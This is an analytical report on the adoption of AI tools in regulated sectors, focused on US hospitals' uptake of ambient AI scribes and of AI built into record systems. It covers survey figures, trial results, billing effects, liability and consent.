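# Why some AI tools spread fast in conservative regulated sectors

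## Why regulated sectors adopt slowly, and how to measure spread

Medicine, law and banking are regulated sectors, meaning that governments and professional bodies decide who may work in them, which products they may use and who is held responsible for harm. Organisations in these sectors usually take years to adopt a new technology. But since about 2023, the same hospitals, law firms and banks have adopted a few artificial intelligence (AI) tools within two or three years, while other AI tools, some older and better tested, have hardly spread.

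Different uses of AI can spread at different speeds within a single profession. In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) from the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, 39% of physicians reported using AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Over the same period, the share using AI to assist with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%.

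### Where the delay comes from

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear much of the software that diagnoses disease before a vendor may sell it. State laws reserve diagnosis and prescribing for licensed people and most legal advice for lawyers. Banks need approval for fewer individual products, but supervisors examine how they manage the models they use for decisions such as lending.

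Doctors and lawyers also take a personal risk when they use AI, because acting on a faulty output can lead to a malpractice suit or the loss of their licence. Few court rulings settle how much of the blame the vendor or employer should carry. The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules had the best average rank, and 31% of physicians ranked them first.

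Procurement also slows adoption. Hospitals, firms and banks hold confidential records, so a new vendor has to get through a security review, a contract review and often a committee of future users before anyone signs. This process does seem to build some trust. Of the physicians the AMA surveyed, 71% worried about patient privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, against 42% with tools their institution provides.

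Payment rules can remove the reason to buy a tool. US insurers pay hospitals and doctors largely for listed services at set prices, so a tool that makes a diagnosis more accurate may cost the hospital money and earn it nothing. Similarly, if a law firm bills by the hour, a tool that halves the time spent on a contract also halves the bill.

Old software and untrained staff slow down the tools that get past these obstacles. In 2008, many hospitals ran separate computer systems for radiology and for ordering medicines (Silva, 2009, *Only 1.5% of nonfederal hospitals report having full EHRs*; EHRs are electronic health records). A new tool that needs data from both systems has to connect to both. Staff must also learn the tool on top of their ordinary work. In the AMA's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of the others had received "a lot".

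### Hospital record systems before and after 2009

The move from paper to electronic records suggests how long these delays last and what shortens them. Silva described a survey of nearly 3,000 US hospitals, taken before any subsidy. Only 1.5% had a comprehensive record system, and about 8% had a basic one in at least one unit. Of the hospitals without a system, 73.5% named lack of capital as a barrier, 44.2% maintenance costs, 35.3% resistance from doctors and 31.9% an unclear return on investment.

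In February 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. An acute care hospital that took part received a base payment of $2 million plus an amount that depended on its number of discharges, and the total could exceed $6 million. A physician could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. From 2015 Medicare would cut its payments to those that did not take part. To qualify, hospitals and doctors had to certify that they met the programme's "Meaningful Use" standards for using the software, not just buy it. These standards grew stricter over three stages, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*. The government also created 62 regional support centres with $657 million of funding,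 according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency responsible for certifying record systems, tracks the results. These figures come from ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026):

| Year | Hospitals with an electronic record system | Office-based physicians with one |
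|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% |
| 2012 | 44% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% |
| 2016 | 88% | 77% |
| 2018 | 98% | 82% |
| 2024 | 99% | 91% |

Hospitals took about nine years after the Act passed to reach near-universal adoption, even with more than $20 billion of public money and the threat of penalties.

Some hospitals would have bought these systems without the subsidy. To estimate the subsidy's effect, Julia Adler-Milstein and a colleague at Harvard compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the payments with 851 that were not, from 2008 to 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives their figures. Among eligible hospitals, adoption grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year after, an increase of 11. Among ineligible hospitals, it grew by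 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 after, an increase of 3.2. The difference between the two increases, about 8 points a year, is the estimated effect of the subsidy. This estimate assumes that adoption in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the payments. That assumption is open to some doubt because Congress wrote the payments for acute care hospitals, so the ineligible hospitals were mostly a different kind of institution.

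The starting figure of 9% depends on a strict definition of adoption. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, re-examined the 2008 survey data and found that the 9% covers only hospitals with all ten functions on a fixed list in at least one clinical unit, so a hospital with nine of the ten did not count. By other measures, the 2008 figure could be 30% (allowing for errors in the survey answers), 42% (reaching the third stage on an industry scale), 58% (the average share of the ten functions in place) or 73% (hospitals that reported at least a partial system). About 28% of hospitals already had eight or nine of the ten functions. A subsidy could help these hospitals reach all ten quickly, and Everson and colleagues warn that the low baseline can lead people to overestimate what the incentives achieved.

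According to *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*, the official series also changed what it counts, from systems with certain functions up to 2013 to government-certified systems from 2014, so part of the jump between 2012 and 2014 may come from the new definition. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-pandemic assessment*, kept the older categories and found that by 2019, 81.2% of hospitals had basic systems and 63.2% had comprehensive ones, well below the official 98% for 2018.

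Even so, the payments very probably sped up adoption a great deal. Hospitals received $3.3 million each on average, and 98% of those eligible took part, while physicians received about $31,000 each and 60% took part. Hospitals started behind physicians in adoption but had overtaken them by 2012.

### Four measures of spread

The dispute over the 9% figure is about what counts as adoption, and the same confusion affects most statements about AI adoption. Four measures help distinguish the different meanings of the term.

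Organisational adoption means that an institution buys or deploys a tool, whether or not its staff use it. Individual use means that a professional chooses to use the tool regularly. Depth of use is the share of eligible work, such as visits, scans or documents, for which people use the tool. Reliance is how often a professional replaces their own judgement with the tool's output. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from adoption.

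Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who see 10,000 patients a month. It buys a program that suggests diagnoses and licenses it for every department, so organisational adoption is 100%. Forty doctors use it regularly, so individual use is 40%. Those doctors see about 4,000 of the patients but open the program for only 1,500, so depth of use is 15% of all patients. For 75 of those 1,500, the doctor had one diagnosis in mind but switched to a different one that the program suggested, so reliance is 5%.

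A vendor could truthfully announce that the whole hospital has adopted its program, even though the program has less than a 1% chance of changing an arriving patient's diagnosis.

The four numbers need not fall in this order. Lawyers or doctors can use a public chatbot at work without their employer's approval, so individual use can occur without organisational adoption. Reliance is also a poor measure for some tools. An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the note for the doctor to edit and sign, so the doctor often has no earlier version to give up. The nearest equivalent is how often the doctor signs the draft unchanged.

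### Why surveys disagree

Most published figures on AI adoption come from surveys, and small changes in a survey can change the results substantially. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, with no sign that firms had suddenly changed their behaviour.

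The choice of whom to count matters as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. Large firms are few but employ most people and adopt more, so counting by employee raises the figure. That probably explains only part of the gap, because when Census Bureau researchers weighted their own survey by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), they got only 32%. Allen suggests that question wording may account for some of the rest, and that the senior executives who answered the survey behind the 78% may now feel pressure to report AI use.

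Measured adoption also depends on how often someone must use a tool to count as a user. While 41% of workers used generative AI at all, only 12% used it daily. Some surveys count use once a month and others count only daily use, and headlines rarely make clear which definition was used.

Law shows all of these problems at once. Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that about 79% of legal professionals had adopted AI. Law360's *Most Legal Professionals Say They Have Adopted Some AI* reports that 34% of these adopters described their adoption as minimal and only 8%, or roughly 6% of everyone surveyed, described it as universal. Curl's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession* contrasts Clio's figure with Thomson Reuters' finding that 28% of law firms were actively using AI. Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to lawyers, so a vendor's interest can't be the only reason for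 the higher figure, and the two surveys differ in that Clio counted people while Thomson Reuters counted firms.

Surveys by bodies with nothing to sell give figures in between. The American Bar Association found that 30% of lawyers used AI in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier, according to LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). The legal regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, VLSB+C (2026), found that 36.7% did in its 2025 census of lawyers.

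The bar association's sample was 512 lawyers. If it were random, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, which is tolerable. For a subgroup of 50 lawyers from one specialty, it would be about 14 points. A bigger sample would not correct the bias caused by some lawyers choosing not to reply. Lawyers who have just started using AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and the size of that effect is usually unknown.

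A press release can misstate the results of a careful survey. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts the share of physicians who use AI in their practices at 81%. The report labels that figure "awareness or use", which combines the 72% who use AI for at least one purpose with the 9% who are unsure what their practice offers. Only 28% use AI to document visits or billing codes.

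Allen's figures also give reason to doubt that regulation alone makes a sector slow to adopt AI. About 30% of financial firms and 63% of finance workers reported using AI, among the highest rates in the five large industries compared, while health care lagged. The tools, or how organisations buy them, must explain the rest of the difference.

### What might predict speed

The older theory comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas and products spread. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations*, a university reference guide, lists the five attributes that he thought determine how fast an innovation spreads, each as potential adopters perceive it. Relative advantage is how much better the new thing seems than the old. Compatibility is how well it fits existing values, experience and needs. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use. Trialability is whether people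 can test it on a small scale first. Observability is how visible its results are to others.

Rogers's list leaves out two things that matter in hospitals, law firms and banks. One is who pays, which the HITECH Act changed with large effect. The other is who answers for a mistake. Seven features of an AI tool, some of them close relatives of Rogers's attributes, are reasonable candidates:

- Burden relieved: a tool should spread faster if it takes over work that its users dislike, so that the people who must change their habits also get the benefit.
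- Liability and sign-off: it should spread faster if a licensed professional reviews each output and already carried the responsibility for that kind of work.
- Checking cost: it should spread faster if the user can find out quickly, and without special skill, whether an output is right.
- Workflow fit: it should spread faster if it works inside the software that staff already have open.
- Bundling: it should spread faster if the vendor adds it to a product that the customer has already bought and reviewed.
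- Payment: it should spread faster if the organisation that pays for it also recovers the cost, through an insurer, a subsidy or saved labour.
- Proof of benefit: it should spread faster if good trials show that it improves results, which 88% of the AMA's physicians rated as important.

These features often occur together, so they are hard to test separately. A tool that a vendor builds into a hospital's record system is bundled, but it usually also appears on the doctor's existing screen and needs less security review. If it spread quickly, it would be unclear which feature was responsible.

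## AI note-taking for doctors

In 2023 a few large US hospitals began offering their doctors AI scribes, which draft the note of a visit from a recording. By mid-2025, most hospitals that use Epic, the largest US record system, had adopted a scribe or were installing one. They did so without a subsidy like the one that paid for electronic records, and mostly before anyone had published a randomised trial of the scribes.

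### From conversation to signed note

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, in January 2025. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, describe how it works there:

1. The clinician asks the patient for consent to record the visit.
2. The clinician starts a recording in Haiku, Epic's phone app, and then talks to the patient as usual.
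3. When the visit ends, the clinician stops the recording, and the system sends a transcript to Microsoft's servers.
4. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, turns the transcript into a draft. Within minutes the draft is ready in four parts: the patient's account of the illness, the physical examination, the test results, and the assessment and plan.
5. The clinician pulls these parts into a note template, corrects the mistakes and adds whatever is missing.
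6. The clinician signs the note, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

The scribe works only from the conversation, so a doctor who examines a knee in silence has to add the findings by hand. Stanford's emergency department used the same product in much the same way. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the department's notes also included a statement that the clinician had told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text.

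### The work that scribes take over

Doctors write notes to inform other clinicians and to justify their bills to insurers, and many finish them at home in the evening. A 2016 study that timed doctors in four specialties found that they spent nearly two hours on documentation for every hour of direct care. More recent figures reported by NEJM Clinician are lower. Before AI scribes arrived, primary care clinicians spent about one hour in the record system per hour of care, medical specialists about 50 minutes and surgeons about 45. The studies measured time differently, so the burden has not necessarily halved.

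Clinicians seem to want scribes, which is unusual for hospital software. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rapid uptake largely to demand from clinicians who want relief from documentation. Some of these researchers work for Ambience Healthcare, which sells scribes, so they have an interest in saying so. But in Vanderbilt's survey of scribe users, 67% of the 209 who replied said they would be very disappointed to lose the tool, and another 24% somewhat disappointed. Only 22% of the users surveyed replied, and Vanderbilt did not survey clinicians who had never tried the tool, so the share of all clinicians who feel this way is probably lower.

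### How many hospitals have adopted one

Two researchers at Emory University made the best available count of hospitals adopting AI scribes, in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Of 6,561 US hospitals enrolled in Medicare, they identified 2,784 that used Epic in June 2025. Epic's online marketplace for other companies' software listed 12 scribes at the time. With Epic's permission, the researchers obtained the names of the health systems that had installed or were installing at least one of them. On this count, 1,744 of the Epic hospitals (62.6%) had adopted a scribe. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, accounted for more than 80% of the installations.

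This figure is a loose measure of organisational adoption. The researchers linked hospitals to health systems by matching their website addresses and counted every hospital in an adopting system as an adopter, so a 20-hospital system that had started installing a scribe in one hospital would count as 20 adopters. The count leaves out scribes that doctors used without going through Epic's marketplace, and every hospital on another record system. If none of the hospitals on other record systems had a scribe, the national figure would be 27%, so the true share of US hospitals with a scribe probably lay between 27% and 63%.

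The researchers then estimated how adoption varied with each characteristic of a hospital while holding the others constant:

| Hospital characteristic | Estimated adoption |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter by workload | 61.7% |
| Highest quarter by workload | 73.1% |
| Lowest quarter by operating margin | 58.0% |
| Highest quarter by operating margin | 67.6% |
| Outside a metropolitan area | 54.3% |
| In a metropolitan area | 64.7% |
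| For-profit | 28.8% |
| Government-owned | 45.0% |
| Nonprofit | 70.2% |

Workload here means outpatient visits plus inpatient days, divided by the number of full-time staff. Hospitals with heavier workloads were more likely to adopt scribes, as one would expect if scribes spread because they relieve a burden. Richer hospitals were also more likely to adopt them, which suggests that cost held some of the others back. Both differences are only about ten percentage points, and the data on hospital characteristics come from surveys that ended in 2023. Adoption differed much more by ownership, which matters for whether hospitals buy scribes to raise revenue.

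Scribes have spread less in Britain. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports on an online survey of 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, in which 14% were using a scribe, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to.

### How often doctors use them

Hospitals with a scribe differ widely in how much their doctors use it, and studies report this in ways that are hard to compare:

| Setting | Clinicians | Share who used the scribe | Depth of use |
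|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, first ten weeks | 2,400 | 51% | 20% of all visit notes |
| UCLA trial, two months | about 159 | not reported | 30% to 34% of visits |
| Five academic centres, 2023 to 2025 | 8,581 | 21% | 32% of users had the scribe on for at least half of their visits |
| Cleveland Clinic, after a year | 6,130 | 79% | 70% of eligible visits, among established users |

The Cleveland Clinic's 70% is the newest figure and the highest. But it covers only established users, whom Merlino and colleagues define as clinicians who have used the tool at least 50 times, so it leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. Vanderbilt's 20% covers every visit note, including those by clinicians who never opened the tool. The rollouts also differed. The Cleveland Clinic required training before it gave anyone access, made the vendor's contract depend on how many clinicians the vendor brought on,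 and gave department heads dashboards of their staff's progress. Vanderbilt put instructions on a website and let people choose, and only 25 people attended its webinars and customisation sessions. The Cleveland approach may well produce deeper use, but it is hard to tell with only one hospital of each kind and different definitions.

Heavy users may make up more than 32% of AI scribe users at the five academic centres. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that 577 of the 1,809 users had the scribe on for at least half of their notes, 780 used it for fewer, and the researchers could not determine the proportion for the other 452. Excluding those 452, the share of heavy users is 43%.

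Wright and colleagues asked clinicians why they did not use the scribe more. Some gave practical reasons: the tool ran only on Apple devices, they had not heard of it, or they had no time to set it up. Many clinicians write a note by copying the patient's last one and updating it, which the scribe did not support. Others said that the drafts were too long or contained errors, that correcting them took longer than writing from scratch, or that patients with many problems were too complicated for the tool. A faster rollout would solve only the practical problems, because the others come from the quality of the drafts and how particular doctors work.

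In 2025, a hospital typically offered a scribe to all its clinicians, roughly a fifth to a half of them tried it, and most of those used it for a minority of their visits. Scribes could therefore be drafting only a small fraction of the notes that US doctors write, even with the 62.6% figure for hospitals.

### What the trials found, and when

In a trial from November 2024 to January 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two competing AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Nabla users cut the time they spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance (the interval ran from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase).

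Physicians in both scribe groups nevertheless reported less burnout and a lighter workload. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, DAX users scored 39.9 points lower than the control group and Nabla users 31.7 points lower, although the interval for Nabla just included zero. These differences may be inflated, because the physicians had volunteered to try a scribe and knew whether they had received one. On the other hand, they used the scribes for only about a third of visits, so any benefit on those visits would look smaller when averaged over all visits.

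A second trial, by Afshar and colleagues in Wisconsin, followed 66 clinicians in two states for 24 weeks. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but in a random order, so researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians with the scribe spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes and scored 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale of exhaustion and disengagement. They also seemed to work half an hour less outside office hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations.

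The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, is observational. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic centres, before and after adoption. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* gives these as relative decreases of 10% and 3%. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week. The Medical Republic gives this as 0.49 a day, but only the weekly figure fits the study's estimate of $167 in extra revenue per month, which works out to about two extra visits at roughly $80 each.

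Time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe for more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time as the average user. But they chose how often to use it, so they may be the people it suits best.

These savings are much smaller than users believe. Vanderbilt's respondents estimated they saved six minutes per visit, which for a doctor with 16 visits a day would be more than an hour and a half, about six times the figure from the five academic centres. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 physicians, the vast majority of users thought the scribe had cut their documentation time, but those who actually saved the most time were those who had previously spent the most on notes. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the study of five centres, says the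 time savings are unlikely to explain all of the reduction in burnout. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one, or looking at a patient less tiring than looking at a keyboard, even if neither is much quicker.

Estimates of the time saved still differ. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US body that assesses health technology, cites a saving of only about two hours per physician per year in *Administrative AI* (2026). An average user at the five academic centres would save that much in eight clinic days. Reports from autumn 2026 also show modest savings. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time on notes, though the notes became longer. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that after-hours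 charting there fell by up to 16.6%, but "up to" usually describes the best result among several groups.

Most of the hospitals that bought AI scribes did so before any of these results were published. The Emory count of adopters dates from June 2025. The UCLA trial came out in November 2025, the Wisconsin study in December, and the study of five academic centres in April 2026.

Hospitals did have weaker evidence to go on, such as their own pilots. Vanderbilt tested DAX for eight months with about 90 clinicians before it bought an enterprise licence. In a 2024 study at six health systems, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe (*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 2025). The 263 clinicians surveyed had volunteered, and the study had no control group. It was published in October 2025, so in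 June 2025 probably only the six systems knew the results.

For AI scribes, the timing is evidence against the idea that good trials speed adoption. Trialability and observability, two of the attributes Rogers listed, fit the record better. A doctor can try a scribe on one patient and judge the draft within minutes, and a hospital can test one for a few months at little risk.

### Billing

Scribes can also earn money for hospitals. US insurers price most office visits by level, and level 5 pays the most. The clinician chooses the level, and the note has to justify it. Bobby DuPre, a medical information chief at FMOL Health, thinks scribes raise billing in three ways (Advisory Board, 2026). Tired doctors often write only enough to justify a level 3 visit, whereas a scribe records everything and may show that the visit qualified for level 4 or 5. Scribes also suggest billing codes that a doctor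 might have left out, and doctors who spend less time on notes can see more patients.

The size of the effect varies a great deal with the method of the study:

| Source | Comparison | Extra revenue per clinician per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | Users and non-users among 8,581 clinicians | $167, from extra visits |
| Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* | Users and non-users among 1,565 physicians | about $254 |
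| Frost (2026), in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* | 23 clinicians before and after, with no control group | $379 from higher levels, $2,629 with extra visits |
| PHTI, citing a report on a scribe vendor | One multihospital system after it adopted the scribe | $1,004 |

The two studies with control groups found the smallest effects. Holmgren and colleagues followed physicians at the University of California, San Francisco from 2023 to 2025. Each week, those who adopted a scribe saw 0.80 more patients and billed 1.81 more relative value units, which Medicare uses to price services. The extra units were worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. The researchers could not tell whether the extra billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for a more complex visit than took place).

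The two higher estimates are less reliable. Frost's $2,629 comes from McLeod Health, a regional system in the Carolinas, and depends mostly on an 8.5% rise in visits that the researchers acknowledge could be seasonal. McLeod's leadership had asked clinicians to use the time they saved to finish work earlier, not to see more patients. The $1,004 has been repeated more widely than its evidence warrants. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) reports it as a finding in PHTI's October 2026 report, but PHTI's April report traces it to a document about the customers of Suki, a scribe company.

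Insurers have responded to the change in billing. In October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, and one of Aetna's plans applies similar reviews (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). According to PHTI, several insurers have since paused or withdrawn such policies after objections from doctors and state regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict them. In September 2026 insurers were citing studies that AI billing tools raise health costs, while the companies that make the tools blamed the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*).

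These countermeasures could speed up adoption. Dai and colleagues point out that if insurers respond to higher billing by cutting their rates for everyone, a clinic without a scribe gets the lower rates but never had the extra revenue. Each clinic then has a reason to adopt early, even if clinics as a group end up no better off.

### Did revenue drive the spread?

PHTI argues in its October 2026 report that the AI tools that spread fastest in health care are those that suit insurers' practice of paying by volume of services. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Axios that administrative tools "are not regulated, and they can make money" (Owens, 2026, *AI's rocky road in health care*). AI scribes must still comply with privacy and recording laws, but their vendors avoid the FDA clearance that diagnostic products often need, which very likely shortened the path to market.

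Estimated adoption was 28.8% at for-profit hospitals and 70.2% at nonprofit hospitals, the opposite of what one would expect if hospitals bought scribes mainly to bill more. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* suggests that for-profit hospitals may be less willing to bear near-term costs when the financial return is uncertain. The return was still uncertain in June 2025, since the UCSF study did not appear until January 2026.

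The ownership gap is not conclusive, though. The sample contained only about 330 for-profit hospitals, and large chains own many of them, so a few head-office decisions could account for much of the gap. A chain that built its own scribe, or bought one outside Epic's marketplace, would count as a non-adopter. For-profit hospitals may also employ fewer of their outpatient doctors directly, in which case the extra fees would go to someone else.

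Other evidence suggests that revenue was not the original motive. Vanderbilt bought its licence to reduce the documentation burden and keep its clinicians, and it did not ask them to see more patients. It recovered about 40% of the cost by cancelling contracts for remote human scribes and relying less on in-person ones. British general practitioners have much less to gain from higher coding than US doctors, yet 14% of them were using AI scribes.

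Vendors later began selling scribes as a source of revenue. Dai and colleagues quote Ambience's July 2025 funding announcement, which promoted the product's effect on billing. They see this as a shift away from the earlier emphasis on saving doctors time. The most plausible account is that hospitals first bought scribes to relieve doctors, and that extra billing has since made the cost easier to justify. It is unclear how far scribes would have spread without that revenue, because no country or payment system offers a clean comparison.

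### Errors and liability

AI scribes make mistakes. In the UCLA trial, physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 to 2.8 on a five-point scale), and there was one mild adverse event. Among the 141 British general practitioners who used a scribe, 32% said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. The errors were most common in consultations with several people, in complicated histories and in visits not in English.

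Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that clinicians are liable for mistakes in the notes they sign, whether or not they used AI to write them. He found no public malpractice case involving an AI scribe as of September 2026, although Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told him "that doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice claims can take years to reach court, so the absence of cases after three years is weak evidence that AI scribes are safe.

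Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, warns that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read AI-drafted notes closely. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that in November 2026 doctors were asking for legal protection from liability for AI mistakes in general.

Physicians in the AMA's survey ranked clear liability rules above every other regulatory action, yet AI scribes have spread without such rules. A likely reason is that a scribe gives the doctor no new kind of responsibility, because doctors have always had to answer for what their notes contain. A scribe's draft is also easier to check than the output of other AI tools, because the doctor was in the room and can compare it with a conversation that ended minutes ago. Omissions are harder to spot than invented details, though, and checking gets harder as notes get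 longer or when a doctor leaves a day's drafts until the evening.

### Recording and consent

AI scribes record private medical conversations, and hospitals differ in how they ask patients for consent. Only 63% of British general practitioners who used scribes routinely sought consent, though no more than 10% of patients refused when asked. Recording without consent is riskier in US states that require everyone in a conversation to agree to be recorded.

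Patients have begun to sue over AI note-taking. In a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, the plaintiffs allege that the hospital let Abridge take recordings of patients offsite and use them to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). In one of the first US rulings on access to such recordings, a Washington judge held that patients have no right to exam-room audio because it serves administrative purposes and is akin to handwritten notes (AMA, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*).

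These cases came too late to affect the 2025 adoption figures. Losing one could cost a hospital a lot of money, but the likely remedies, such as a clearer consent form or a ban on training with patients' recordings, would let it keep using the tool.

### Scribes from the record vendors

The first wave of scribes came from outside companies, which connected their products to the hospital's record system. Merlino and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 100 vendors now sell scribes. Competition has led at least one company, the online doctors' network Doximity, to offer a basic scribe free to verified US clinicians, though they have to transfer the notes into the patient's record themselves.

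Record vendors have since added their own scribes. *Large Language Models in Surgery* lists Epic, Oracle Health and eClinicalWorks (whose scribe is called Sunoh) among them. A hospital that turns on its record vendor's scribe may need no separate contract or security review. This bundling cannot explain the early speed of adoption, because it came after hospitals had already adopted scribes widely, and three outside products made up most of the installations in June 2025. It may well determine which scribes survive, however.

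Workflow fit may better explain why AI scribes spread quickly. When McLeod Health chose its scribe in 2024, it had leading vendors record 15 staged consultations, with staff playing the patients, and asked 25 evaluators to rank the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. Vendor 1 came first with 45% of the points, and vendor 2 got 35%. Both then demonstrated their products inside Epic to a group of physicians. Of the nearly 20 who saw both demonstrations, about 90% preferred vendor 2, whose product could also summarise charts, respond to voice commands and help with billing codes. McLeod bought vendor 2's scribe.

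## AI built into hospital record systems

McLeod Health chose the scribe that worked better inside Epic, but it still had to compare vendors and install its choice. For some other AI tools, a hospital doesn't have to look for a vendor because its record system supplier has already built them in. The two kinds researchers have studied most closely are risk scores, which use the data in a patient's record to estimate the chance that something will go wrong, and draft replies, which suggest answers to the messages patients send their doctors.

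### What it takes to switch one on

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hospitals want early warning of it. Epic's current sepsis score uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. To use a similar score from an outside company, a hospital would have to sign a contract, approve the data transfer, connect the two systems and put the result on a screen that nurses look at. A hospital that runs Epic settled nearly all of this when it bought the record system. Epic already holds the data and has passed the security review, and the score can appear on a screen that staff have open all day.

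Someone still has to choose the score at which the software sends an alert, and nurses and doctors have to respond to the alerts. But this work comes after the hospital decides to switch the tool on, and it falls mostly to people who did not make that decision.

Data on where hospitals get their AI tools fit this account. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 American Hospital Association survey of 2,203 hospitals. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% got the tool only from their record vendor, as did 67% of those that used AI for discharge summaries. Most hospitals got tools that depend less on the record only from other sources. This was true of 73% of those using AI to help interpret medical images and 83% of those with a chatbot for patients.

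### Risk scores and who tests them

A risk score is a form of predictive AI, which uses past data to estimate the likelihood of a future event, whereas generative AI produces new text or images. Hospitals have used predictive models for decades. The share of hospitals with predictive AI connected to their record system rose only from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to federal data cited in *Managing predictive AI as hospitals scale adoption*, published by the record vendor athenahealth. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from their record vendor, 52% had models from a third party and 50% had built their own.

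The 2025 survey figures are lower, at 57% for predictive AI built into the record system and 69% for predictive AI of any kind. The drop probably reflects changes in method rather than hospitals abandoning their models. The 2025 questionnaire split the question in two, and Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as a no, whereas the federal analysts had excluded those answers.

A model that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients or record-keeping habits, so careful hospitals test models on their own data. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues used the 2023 survey to examine how many do this. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups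 of patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own models tested more often, probably because building and testing take the same skills. Another 24% of hospitals with models relied entirely on their record vendor.
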